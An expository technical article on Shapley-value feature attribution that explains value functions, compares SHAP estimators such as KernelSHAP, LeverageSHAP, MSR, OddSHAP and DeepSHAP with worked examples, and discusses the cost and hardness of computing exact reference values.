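# Checking feature-attribution estimators against exact reference values on larger models

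## Feature attribution, Shapley values and the quantity to be checked

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a model and one input, and gives each feature of the input, such as a column in a table or a pixel in an image, a score for how much it contributed to the output. For a bank's model that rates loan applications, the scores for one applicant would show how much income, age and existing debts each raised or lowered the rating. Developers use these scores to debug models, auditors use them to look for reliance on a protected attribute such as sex, and lenders use them to give the reasons the law requires when they refuse credit.

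A linear model's formula nearly gives the scores directly. If the output is β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and so on, feature i adds βᵢxᵢ. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) start from this product in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, their survey of 24 estimation algorithms. They note that it measures the feature's effect relative to a value of zero, which may be an odd baseline for a feature such as a person's height. A deep neural network has no single coefficient per feature, since the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Scoring its features therefore requires a definition of "contributed" that works for any function. The best-known one is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named its use on model predictions SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.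 A SHAP value is a Shapley value computed from a model's prediction on one input.

### Coalitions and the Shapley formula

The vocabulary comes from game theory. Chen and colleagues picture a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. The employees are the players, and any subset of them is a coalition. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, here the profit on a day when exactly the people in S come to work. When player i joins S, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and this change is i's marginal contribution to S. It usually depends on who is already there, so no single marginal contribution can serve as i's share. The Shapley value is a weighted average of them all:

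$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here N is the set of all n players, |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves i out.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an equivalent definition that explains the fraction. If the players are added one at a time in a random order, i's Shapley value is the average change in value when i is added, taken over all possible orders. Of the n! orders, |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! have exactly the members of S before i, and dividing by n! gives the weight. Every coalition size therefore receives the same total weight, 1/n, which the coalitions of that size share equally. With 20 players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20, while any particular coalition of ten has a weight of about one in 1.8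 million.

In attribution the players are features, and a coalition is the set of features that keep their real values while something else stands in for the rest. The value function v(S) is then the model's output on that mixture. A small case shows the whole calculation. Take three players and let a, b and c each equal 1 if the player is kept and 0 if it is not, with

v = max(0, 2a + b + c − 2).

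This is a single neuron of the commonest kind, a rectified linear unit: it forms a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The eight coalitions have these values:

| Players kept | 2a + b + c − 2 | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 0 |
| c | −1 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 2 | 2 |

With n = 3, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single-player coalitions and 1/3 for the pair. Player a adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to {b}, 1 to {c} and 2 to {b, c}, so its Shapley value is 0/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 1. Player b adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to {a}, 0 to {c} and 1 to {a, c}, so its Shapley value is 0/3 + 1/6 + 0/6 + 1/3 = 0.5. Players b and c enter the formula for v in the same way, so c also gets 0.5.

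Rules that need less computation give wrong scores even in this example. Switching on each player by itself gives every player a score of zero, because no player changes the output alone. Switching off each player while the others stay on gives scores of 2, 1 and 1, which add up to twice the output. The Shapley values add up to 2, the difference between v with everyone and v with no one. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with this property that also gives nothing to a player who never changes the value, gives equal shares to interchangeable players, and adds up correctly when two games are summed. The fixed total is useful for checking code, but it is a weak test of accuracy because scores of 2, 0 and 0 would also pass.

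The formula requires v for every coalition, so each extra player doubles the number of values of v to compute. Most people therefore use an estimator, a procedure that approximates the Shapley values from a limited number of model runs or from a trained predictor, and they need to check how accurate the approximation is.

### What stands in for a missing feature

A model usually cannot run on only part of an input, so someone has to choose what replaces the missing features. Most of the literature uses one of three methods.

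The baseline value function fills them from one fixed reference input x′, the baseline, which may be all zeros or the average of the training data:

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere).

The marginal value function replaces the single baseline with an average over many. It draws whole inputs z from the data, puts their values into the empty places and averages the outputs:

v(S) = average over z of f(x on S, z elsewhere).

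In practice z runs over a finite background dataset. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on computing exact Shapley values for neural networks, uses 100 rows in several experiments. The values from those experiments are exact for the 100 rows used, and a different 100 would give slightly different values.

The conditional value function also averages, but only over inputs that agree with x on the features that S keeps:

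v(S) = E[f(X) | X agrees with x on S].

If S contains a person's weight, the conditional version fills in only body-mass indices that occur with that weight. The marginal version fills in indices regardless of weight, so it can combine a heavy person's weight with a slim person's index.

The choice matters as soon as features are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, have about the smallest possible demonstration. The model has two features and uses only one of them: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two features always match, and are (0, 0) half of the time and (1, 1) the other half. The input to explain is (1, 1). Adding a baseline of (0, 0) to their two cases gives the following:

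| | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, nothing kept | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v, feature 1 kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v, feature 2 kept | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v, both kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

All three pairs of Shapley values are exact. The marginal and conditional columns differ only for the coalition that keeps just feature 2. There, conditioning on x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so feature 2 gets credit even though the model never uses it. Scoring an error-free marginal estimator against the conditional values would give an error of 0.25 on each feature, when the total to be shared out is only 0.5. Changing the baseline also changes the values in the baseline column, and with (1, 1) as the baseline, both are zero. Averaging the results for the two baselines gives 0.5 and 0, the marginal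 values. In general, as Chen and colleagues note, marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values over baselines drawn from the data.

Researchers have long disagreed about which version is right. Janzing and colleagues argue firmly for the marginal one. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged, so they argue that the replacement values should be drawn from the data without conditioning. On this view, researchers who tried to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional expectation more closely were approximating the wrong quantity. Chen and colleagues recommend either version, depending on the question. They use marginal values to find out what function the model computes, and conditional values to find out what information it depends on, for instance when a model might be picking up a protected attribute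 through features that correlate with it. They add that the marginal version is clear but runs the model on unrealistic inputs.

Someone testing an estimator does not need to take a side in this argument, as long as the estimator and the reference use the same value function v. The label "SHAP" does not identify v, because Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional expectation and then approximated it with the marginal one, since the conditional expectation is hard to compute. A report of "error against the true SHAP values" is therefore ambiguous unless it states v.

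The value function also determines whether an exact reference can be computed. A baseline value takes one model run per coalition, and a marginal value takes one run for each pairing of a coalition with a background row. A conditional value requires the distribution of the data, which is unknown for real data. The obvious substitute is to average over the training rows that match x on the kept features, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give poor results. If every feature value of x is unique in the training data, as is normal with continuous measurements, then any coalition with at least one member matches only x itself. v(S) is then already the full prediction, and all features get identical scores whatever the model does. They also fitted a linear model with ten features to data on 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the ten coefficients were zero, yet the conditional method gave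 those seven features non-zero attributions, while the baseline method gave them zero. Loosening "match" to "lie within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations" reduced the problem, but the two widths gave different attributions and there was no way to choose between them from the data.

### The rest of the specification

An exact reference is specific to one input, one output and one set of players, as well as to the model and the value function. The input causes the least trouble, since each loan applicant plainly has a separate set of scores. The output is easier to overlook. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) considers logistic regression, where one might want to explain the log-odds, the probability or the yes-or-no decision. Suppose the log-odds are −3 + 4a + 2b, with a and b equal to 1 for the input and 0 for the baseline. On the log-odds, the two features score 4 and 2, so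 b gets a third of the credit. On the probability, they score about 0.68 and 0.22, so b gets roughly a quarter. If the decision is "yes" whenever the probability exceeds one half, they score 1 and 0, so b gets no credit. For a classifier with many classes, one must also choose which class to explain, and it need not be the one the model predicts. In one of their experiments, Boetius and colleagues explain a digit classifier's score for the class "4" on an image of a "2".

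That experiment also shows the effect of how the players are chosen. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and have 784 pixels each. Boetius and colleagues lay an 8 × 8 grid over the image and treat each cell as one player, which keeps or loses all of its pixels together. This reduces the number of players from 784 to 64, and a patch is often a more sensible unit of explanation than a pixel. For the colour photographs of CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), they use segmentation algorithms to group pixels into superpixels, which follow the outlines in the picture, and treat each superpixel as one player.

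Grouping pixels into patches also changes the quantity being computed. If a model outputs 1 only when three pixels are all present and 0 otherwise, each pixel's Shapley value is 1/3. If two of those pixels are merged into one player, the game has two players, both required for an output of 1, so each gets 1/2. The merged pair gets less than the 2/3 its pixels had in total, and the remaining pixel gets more, although the model hasn't changed. Patch values are therefore not a reference for an estimator that works on pixels, even if its pixel scores are first summed within each patch.

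In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the wider family of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. Such reporting is good practice in general, but it is necessary when checking an estimator, because a mismatch in any part of the specification appears as estimator error and its source can't be identified from the resulting number.

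### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Papers on explanation methods often compare them with a "ground truth", which can mean either an exact reference or a planted reference. An exact reference is the exact value of a defined quantity. For example, once the model, input, output, players and value function are fixed, the Shapley values follow by arithmetic, whether or not they are useful as explanations. For a planted reference, researchers design the data or the model so that they know in advance which features the model uses, then check whether an attribution method identifies those features.

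The planted reference and the exact Shapley values can contradict each other. In the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, feature 2 plays no part under the planted reference, but its exact conditional Shapley value is 0.25. An estimator that returns 0.25 for both features estimates the conditional values without error but fails the planted test. An estimator that returns 0.8 and 0 passes the planted test because it singles out the right feature, although it is wrong against every column in the table above.

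Synthetic data adds to the confusion because both kinds of test use it. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released a set of artificial datasets with known distributions, such as multivariate Gaussians. They used these distributions to obtain conditional expectations, which are not available for real data, and so to compute what they call ground-truth Shapley values. One of their metrics is the correlation between a method's scores and those values, so their reference is exact rather than planted, even though the data is artificial. They also let the user choose between conditional and marginal expectations, and observe that conditional values can give importance to features the model does not use, which a test with a planted reference would count as a mistake.

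The main subject here is the exact reference, which can establish whether an estimator computes the quantity it is meant to compute. Planted references are more relevant to the separate question of whether that quantity is a good explanation.

### Why checking is hard where it matters

Boetius and colleagues pointed out in May 2026 that exact SHAP values for neural networks take too much computation to obtain. Researchers therefore evaluate their estimators on toy-sized networks, or on other kinds of model where exact values are feasible, such as ensembles of decision trees. Results from either setting may not generalise to the networks people want to explain.

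An estimator that does well on trees might do equally well on networks, but the linear case shows why this can't be assumed. With a baseline or marginal value function, a feature of a linear model makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, as Boetius and colleagues prove. Any method that averages marginal contributions is therefore exact after looking at a single coalition, so good and bad samplers would get the same perfect score in a test on that model. In the three-player neuron above, player a contributes 0, 1 or 2 depending on which other players are present, so the estimate depends heavily on which coalitions a sampler draws. The difficulty of a test depends on the shape of the value function, and a model chosen because its exact values are easy to compute may well have an unusually easy shape.

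"Toy-sized" also conflates two kinds of size, the number of players and the size of the network. The length of the Shapley formula depends on the number of players. Ten players have 1,024 coalitions whether the network behind v has a hundred parameters or a hundred billion, and 64 players have more than 10¹⁹. An exact reference for a very large network is therefore possible if its input is cut into ten pieces, though it takes about a thousand runs of the network. Evaluating every coalition is infeasible even for a tiny network if it has 64 separate inputs. Passing a test with ten players on a very large network therefore doesn't show how an estimator performs with hundreds of players.

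## How the estimators work and what their errors depend on

An estimator's error has two parts, bias and variance. The bias is the gap between the exact Shapley value and the average estimate over many independent runs, and the variance measures how widely single runs scatter around that average. The mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance. Rerunning the estimator with different random seeds is enough to measure the variance, but it can't reveal bias, because the estimator may return nearly the same wrong score every time. Detecting bias requires a reference value, such as those that Boetius and colleagues propose as a benchmark for SHAP estimators.

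An unbiased estimator equals the exact value on average at every sample size, while a consistent one approaches the exact value as the sample grows but may be biased when the sample is small. An estimator's compute is usually measured by how many times it evaluates v, since each evaluation runs the model at least once. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, argue for this measure over the older one of counting marginal contributions, which is unfair to methods that never compute them.

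### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows from the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders. It draws a random order of the players, adds them one at a time to the empty coalition, and records how much v changes at each step. It repeats this for many orders and averages the changes for each player, which gives an unbiased estimate for any v.

Three orders are enough to show the error on the neuron v = max(0, 2a + b + c − 2):

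| Order of joining | Change when a joins | Change when b joins | Change when c joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exact value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

A fourth order, b, a, c, adds changes of 1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. The averages become 1.25 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.5 for c, so the estimates for a and c improve while the one for b gets worse. Over all six orders, a's change is 0, 1 or 2 equally often, so its variance is 2/3. The average over m independent orders has a variance of 2/(3m) and a typical error of about 0.82/√m. That is 0.08 after 100 orders and 0.008 after 10,000, so each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many orders.

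The number of evaluations this method needs for a given accuracy depends on the spread of each player's marginal contributions and on the number of players. The spread is zero for a linear model and grows with the strength of the interactions. An order of n players takes about n evaluations, so T evaluations cover only about T/n orders. The variance bound that Kolpaczki and colleagues quote for this method is therefore proportional to n/T.

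Many of those evaluations may go to players that hardly affect the model's output. When Chen and colleagues added 100 features with no effect on the model to a ten-feature diabetes dataset, the estimators converged more slowly. The slowdown was smallest for versions that sample each player separately and take more samples for players whose marginal contributions vary most. This adaptive sampling loses the saving in evaluations that comes from walking through an order, where one walk supplies a contribution for every player. The scores are also no longer guaranteed to add up to the right total.

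A related method, multilinear extension sampling, draws a number q between 0 and 1, includes each of the other players with probability q, and records the marginal contribution of the player being evaluated. It is unbiased if q is random. The usual implementation steps through a fixed grid of q values instead, which speeds up convergence but can add bias when the number of coalitions is small.

Following every order with its reverse, called antithetic or paired sampling, reduces the variance with little extra computation. In the neuron above, the orders a, b, c and c, b, a average to the exact values, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and so do the other two pairs of orders. This happens because v equals ab + ac on these eight coalitions, which is a sum of pairwise interactions. In any order, the later of the two players gets all the credit for their interaction, and reversing the order gives it to the other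 player, so each gets the correct half on average.

Raising the neuron's threshold from 2 to 3 breaks this symmetry. The function max(0, 2a + b + c − 3) equals 1 when all three players are present and 0 otherwise, so each exact value is 1/3. Averaging the order a, b, c with its reverse gives estimates of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, because b is in the middle both times and never completes the coalition. Paired permutation sampling will therefore score perfectly on a test game that contains only two-player interactions, but not on one with interactions among three or more players.

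### Using each evaluation for every player

In permutation sampling, each v(S) contributes to the estimates of at most two players, the one who has just joined and the one who joins next. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, describe an alternative called maximum sample reuse (MSR). MSR rewrites player i's Shapley value as a weighted average of v over the coalitions that contain i, minus a weighted average over those that do not. Every coalition either contains i or does not, so every evaluation updates all n estimates.

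MSR's higher variance can outweigh this saving. The variance of permutation sampling depends on differences in v(S) between neighbouring coalitions, while that of MSR depends on the squared size of v(S), which is generally much larger. If a model values a house at 300,000 and each feature shifts the price by a few thousand, MSR has to estimate those shifts by subtracting averages of much larger numbers. Adding a constant to every output would not change the Shapley values, but it could raise MSR's variance considerably.

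SVARM, the method of Kolpaczki and colleagues, also updates many players at once. It alternates between two sampling distributions and keeps two running means per player, one for coalitions with the player and one for coalitions without. A constant added to every coalition value therefore cancels, and the error depends on how widely the values spread around each mean. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove a variance bound proportional to log n/(T − n), which grows much more slowly with the number of players than n/T does. However, the two bounds have different constants, and SVARM's can be far larger when the model's output ranges widely from the empty to the full coalition.

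### KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP

KernelSHAP treats the Shapley values as the coefficients of a linear regression. It approximates v(S) by v(∅) plus one coefficient for each player in S, requires the coefficients to add up to v(N) − v(∅), and minimises the weighted squared error over the coalitions S between the empty and the full one. The weight is

$$w(S) = \frac{1}{|S|\,(n-|S|)\binom{n}{|S|}}$$

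If the regression includes all coalitions, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, whether or not v is linear. For the neuron with threshold 2, which has three players, all the regression weights are equal and the best coefficients are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which match the Shapley values. Yet the fitted linear function is wrong for all six coalitions in the regression. For example, it predicts 1 for {a}, where v is 0, and 1.5 for {a, b}, where v is 1.

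These misses balance in the full regression, so they don't affect its result, but they can when KernelSHAP fits only a sample of the coalitions. Fitting only {a}, {b} and {c} gives every player 2/3, while fitting only the three two-player coalitions gives 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If v were linear, any sample large enough to determine the coefficients would give the exact values, so the error depends on how far v is from its best linear fit.

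The sampled regression is consistent, but nobody has shown that it is unbiased. In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Ian Covert and Su-In Lee measured its bias and variance empirically and found that most of the error was variance and the bias was negligible. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but its variance was significantly higher, and they recommend the original. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026), the unbiased version is equivalent to MSR. This explains the higher variance, because MSR's variance depends on the size of v, while the original's depends only on the part of v that a linear fit leaves unexplained. A tester should still check the settings, since Chen and colleagues note that a regularised variant of KernelSHAP is biased by design to reduce variance.

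*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduced LeverageSHAP, which solves the same regression as KernelSHAP but samples coalitions differently. KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to w(S). With 20 players, about 30 per cent of its draws have 1 or 19 members, and under 3 per cent have 10. LeverageSHAP draws each coalition in proportion to its leverage, which measures how strongly one observation can influence the fitted coefficients. For this regression, that means drawing every size equally often, so with 20 players each size gets about 5 per cent of the draws. The regression then reweights the coalitions to correct for the changed probabilities. Better sampling reduces the variance, but the error still comes from the part of v that a linear function can't represent.

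### Surrogates with a sampled correction

A linear fit is one example of a surrogate, a simple model g that approximates v and whose own Shapley values are quick to compute exactly. Decision trees are another, and they can represent interactions. If v does not belong to the surrogate's family, using the surrogate's Shapley values as the estimate can converge to the wrong value, however many coalitions the surrogate is fitted to. Fumagalli and colleagues call this misspecification bias. It affects estimators such as ProxySPEX, which fits boosted trees, and FourierSHAP, which fits a sparse sum of interaction terms. The full KernelSHAP regression avoids it only because its weights make the errors cancel.

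Witter and colleagues remove this bias with a correction. Shapley values add across games, so φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g) for any g. Their estimator computes the first term exactly and applies MSR to the second:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \phi_i(g) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S\ \text{in sample}} \bigl(v(S)-g(S)\bigr)\,\frac{c_i(S)}{D(S)}$$

Here m is the number of sampled coalitions and D(S) is the probability of drawing S. The factor cᵢ(S) is the weight of v(S) in player i's Shapley value. With p(s) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, it equals p(|S| − 1) if S contains i and −p(|S|) if it does not. Setting g to zero gives plain MSR. With a good surrogate, the variance depends on the square of v(S) − g(S) instead of the square of v(S), so the large common part of the output no longer adds to the variance.

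The correction has to use coalitions that the surrogate did not learn from. The earlier regression on {a}, {b} and {c} gave g = (2/3)(a + b + c). On those three coalitions, the remainder v − g is always −2/3, and the factors for player a are 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. The products sum to zero, so the correction leaves a's estimate at 2/3. On {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, the remainders are −1/3, −1/3 and −4/3, and the factors are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3. These products sum to 1/3, which raises the estimate to the exact value of 1. The same calculation lowers b and c from 2/3 to 1/2. The result is exact only because the three unused coalitions are all that remained. With more players, they would be a sample and the correction would be noisy.

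The correction was zero in the first calculation, and Witter and colleagues prove that, for Shapley values and a linear g fitted in this way, it is always zero on the fitted coalitions. The estimator is then the same as LeverageSHAP. With trees, the correction is not zero but is too small, because trees are fitted to reduce the errors on those same coalitions. The estimate is therefore biased towards the surrogate's own Shapley values.

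Cross-fitting solves the problem while still using every sample. The procedure splits the sampled coalitions into parts, for example ten, fits g on nine, computes the correction on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. The final estimate is the average of the ten results. Since each g is fixed before its correction is computed, a poor surrogate adds variance but no bias. If the sample contains no repeats, the held-out coalitions are all ones that g was not fitted on, and g's errors are larger there than over all coalitions. Witter and colleagues therefore include the known errors on the training coalitions exactly and extrapolate from the held-out ones only to coalitions that were never drawn.

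LinearMSR is this method with a linear g, and TreeMSR uses boosted trees. Unbiasedness helped LinearMSR little. Across 112 pairings of a dataset with a weighting scheme, cross-fitting made LinearMSR more accurate in 53, and LinearMSR's average error on Shapley values was 17 per cent higher than LeverageSHAP's. Cross-fitting made TreeMSR more accurate in 90 of the 112, and the error without it was typically 1.8 times as large, but it multiplied the running time by 2.6 to 9.9.

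The remaining error depends on how closely g fits v. When Witter and colleagues explained random forests or neural networks, the linear surrogate stopped improving after a certain number of samples, while the tree surrogate kept getting closer to v and TreeMSR's error kept falling. With few samples, the trees are poorly trained and TreeMSR does worse than KernelSHAP. For datasets with 30 or more features, the exact references came from random forests, which a tree-based surrogate is unusually well suited to imitate, so TreeMSR's accuracy there may not carry over to other kinds of model.

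### The odd part of the value function

The success of paired sampling has a general explanation, which Fumagalli and colleagues published in 2026. Any value function splits into two components:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The odd component changes sign when S is swapped for its complement, and the even component stays the same. Only the odd component affects the Shapley values. Let S be a coalition without player i, and let T contain all players outside S except i. Adding i to T gives the complement of S, and T is the complement of S with i added. For an even function, i's marginal contributions to S and T are therefore equal and opposite, and they cancel because the Shapley formula gives them the same weight.

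For the neuron with threshold 2, the odd part is a + 0.5b + 0.5c − 1, which is linear, and its coefficients are the Shapley values. If KernelSHAP samples each coalition together with its complement, the regression separates into a fit to the odd part and a fit to the even part, and only the fit to the odd part affects the answer. Two pairs, {a} with {b, c} and {b} with {a, c}, are then enough to give the exact values. On the neuron with threshold 3, the same two pairs give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because the odd part contains a three-player interaction that no linear function can match.

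Fumagalli and colleagues' own estimator, OddSHAP, models some of these larger interactions. It works as follows:

1. It samples coalitions in complementary pairs.
2. It fits boosted trees to the sampled values and reads off the strongest interactions that involve an odd number of players.
3. It runs the weighted regression on single-player terms plus the selected interactions, and computes the Shapley values exactly from the coefficients.

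The interactions are Fourier terms, χ_T(S) = (−1)^|S∩T|, where T is the set of interacting players. A term is odd exactly when T has an odd number of members, so the regression can leave out the even terms. A player's score is −2 times the sum of β_T/|T| over the odd terms that include the player, where β_T is the fitted coefficient of χ_T.

OddSHAP can go wrong in the selection step. By default, it uses one regression term for every ten evaluations. With 100 players and 10,000 evaluations, that leaves room for 900 interactions, although there are 161,700 possible three-player interactions alone. The method works well if a few interactions carry most of the effect and less well if many small ones do. Adding more terms doesn't solve this, because in the experiments too many of them led to overfitting and the error rose again. With fewer than ten evaluations per player, OddSHAP skips the regression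 and returns the trees' own Shapley values, which brings back the misspecification bias. Because pairing provides only m/2 independent observations from m evaluations, it isn't guaranteed to beat unpaired sampling, although it did on every dataset in that comparison.

Another approach is to assume that interactions among many players are zero. The fractional factorial method, which Fumagalli and colleagues include as a competitor, does this for interactions among five or more players. It evaluates a planned set of coalitions whose number grows with the square of the number of players. The method was highly accurate on most of the tree models but much less accurate on a language network and an image network. The researchers estimated the interactions in each model and found that those among many players were negligible in the trees but substantial in the networks.

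### Learned explainers and propagation rules

Some methods avoid sampling coalitions for each new input. FastSHAP trains a second network, the explainer, to output all the scores for an input in one pass. Its training objective is KernelSHAP's regression error, averaged over many inputs, so a perfect explainer would return exact Shapley values. In practice, limited capacity, training data and optimisation introduce errors, and Chen and colleagues point out that separate training runs produce different scores. Rerunning a trained explainer on the same input gives the same scores. More training may reduce the error, but users have no setting they can raise at explanation time to eliminate it. Because training minimises an average over inputs, errors on unusual inputs can be large even when the average error is low.

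In FastSHAP, v itself is another source of error. FastSHAP estimates conditional Shapley values and gets v(S) from another trained model, which predicts the original model's output when some features are missing. Even if the explainer solved its regression perfectly, its scores would still contain that model's errors. Finally, FastSHAP spreads any gap between the sum of its scores and the required total evenly over the features, which can only reduce the scores' Euclidean distance from the exact values.

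DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the input and on a baseline, then passes the difference in output back through the layers. At each neuron, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its weighted sum and uses this ratio to pass credit back to the neuron's inputs. DeepSHAP averages the resulting scores over many baselines to approximate marginal Shapley values.

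The rule is exact for one of the two neurons and wrong for the other. With threshold 2 and a baseline of zeros, the weighted sum rises from −2 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, a rate of one half. The inputs add 2, 1 and 1 to the sum, so their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which match the exact values. With threshold 3, the sum rises from −3 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, a rate of one quarter. The scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but the exact values are 1/3 each. The rule uses only the start and end points, so its scores don't reflect that all three inputs are equally necessary. In a deep network, such errors can accumulate from layer to layer. Repeating the calculation gives the same scores, and adding baselines improves the approximation of the data distribution but doesn't change the rule.

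DASP, another propagation method, has lower bias than DeepLIFT but takes more computation. For each coalition size, it treats the input from a random coalition as normally distributed and passes the mean and variance through the network. Its bias comes from assuming that the inputs to each neuron are independent, which fails beyond the first layer because the neurons feeding later layers share inputs. L-Shapley and C-Shapley, designed for images and text, are biased because they use only coalitions of a player's neighbours and so miss any interaction with distant players.

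### Error sources by estimator

In the table, "remainder" means v − g, the part of the value function that a surrogate fails to fit.

| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Property of v that makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | None | Falls as 1/m for m orders; depends on the spread of marginal contributions | Strong interactions; many players, since each order takes about n evaluations |
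| MSR | None | Depends on the squared size of v(S) | Outputs that are large compared with the features' effects |
| SVARM | None | Depends on the spread of coalition values | Outputs that range widely across coalitions |
| KernelSHAP | Negligible in tests; vanishes with more samples | Depends on the remainder of a linear fit | Strong interactions; with pairing, those among three or more players |
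| LeverageSHAP | Vanishes with more samples | As for KernelSHAP, with a better choice of coalitions | As for KernelSHAP |
| LinearMSR | None with cross-fitting | Depends on the remainder of a linear fit | As for KernelSHAP |
| TreeMSR | None with cross-fitting; otherwise towards the trees' own values | Depends on the remainder of a tree fit | Poor surrogate fit, including too few samples for the number of players |
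| Surrogate without correction | Remains unless v belongs to the surrogate's family | Depends on how much the fit changes between samples | Poor surrogate fit |
| OddSHAP | Vanishes as the sample approaches all coalitions; that of a tree surrogate below ten evaluations per player | Depends on odd interactions outside the selected terms | Many odd interactions of similar strength |
| FastSHAP | Remains after training | None between repeated queries; scores differ between training runs | Attributions that are hard to predict from the input |
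| DeepSHAP | Remains | None for a fixed set of baselines | Interactions that the Rescale rule misallocates |

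## Exact values by enumeration, and why tests stay small

The direct way to get exact Shapley values is enumeration: compute v for every coalition and apply the formula. It works for any model and involves no sampling, so the only error left is rounding. There are three steps:

1. Number the coalitions from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Each number, written with n binary digits, stands for one coalition, with a 1 for every player it keeps.
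2. Compute v(S) once for each coalition and store it.
3. For each player i, multiply every stored value by the weight cᵢ(S) from MSR, which is positive if S contains i and negative if it does not, and add up the products.

The neuron with threshold 2 has only three non-zero values: 1 for {a, b}, 1 for {a, c} and 2 for {a, b, c}. All three coalitions contain a, so a's score is 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 1. Only {a, c} lacks b, so its term is subtracted, and b's score is 1/6 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.5.

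Computing each v(S) only once takes 2ⁿ evaluations, while code that goes through the marginal contributions player by player takes about n × 2ⁿ. For 20 players, that is 1.05 million evaluations instead of 21 million. The program can add each value to n running totals and then discard it, because the weight of v(S) in player i's attribution depends only on the size of S and whether it contains i. Implementations don't always do this. Boetius and colleagues found that the enumeration routine in the widely used shap library ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card once there were more than 2²⁰ coalitions.

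### What enumeration costs

With the marginal value function and 100 background rows, each coalition takes 100 model runs. At a million runs a second, one input takes this long:

| Players | Coalitions | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.1 seconds |
| 14 | 16,384 | 1.6 million | 1.6 seconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 105 million | 105 seconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 30 hours |
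| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 110 trillion | 3.5 years |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 1.15 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 million years |

A computer a thousand times faster would allow only ten more players in the same time.

A million runs a second is plausible for a small network on tabular data, but not for a large one. At 100 runs a second, 14 players take four and a half hours and 20 players take 12 days. Replacing the 100 background rows with a single baseline cuts these times to under three minutes and about three hours, but it also changes the value function. A test also needs more than one input, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

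### What the hardness results prove

For some models, such as decision trees, faster algorithms compute the same values without visiting every coalition. For neural networks in general, such an algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. The evidence comes from complexity theory, where an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many true-or-false inputs satisfy a given logical formula. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

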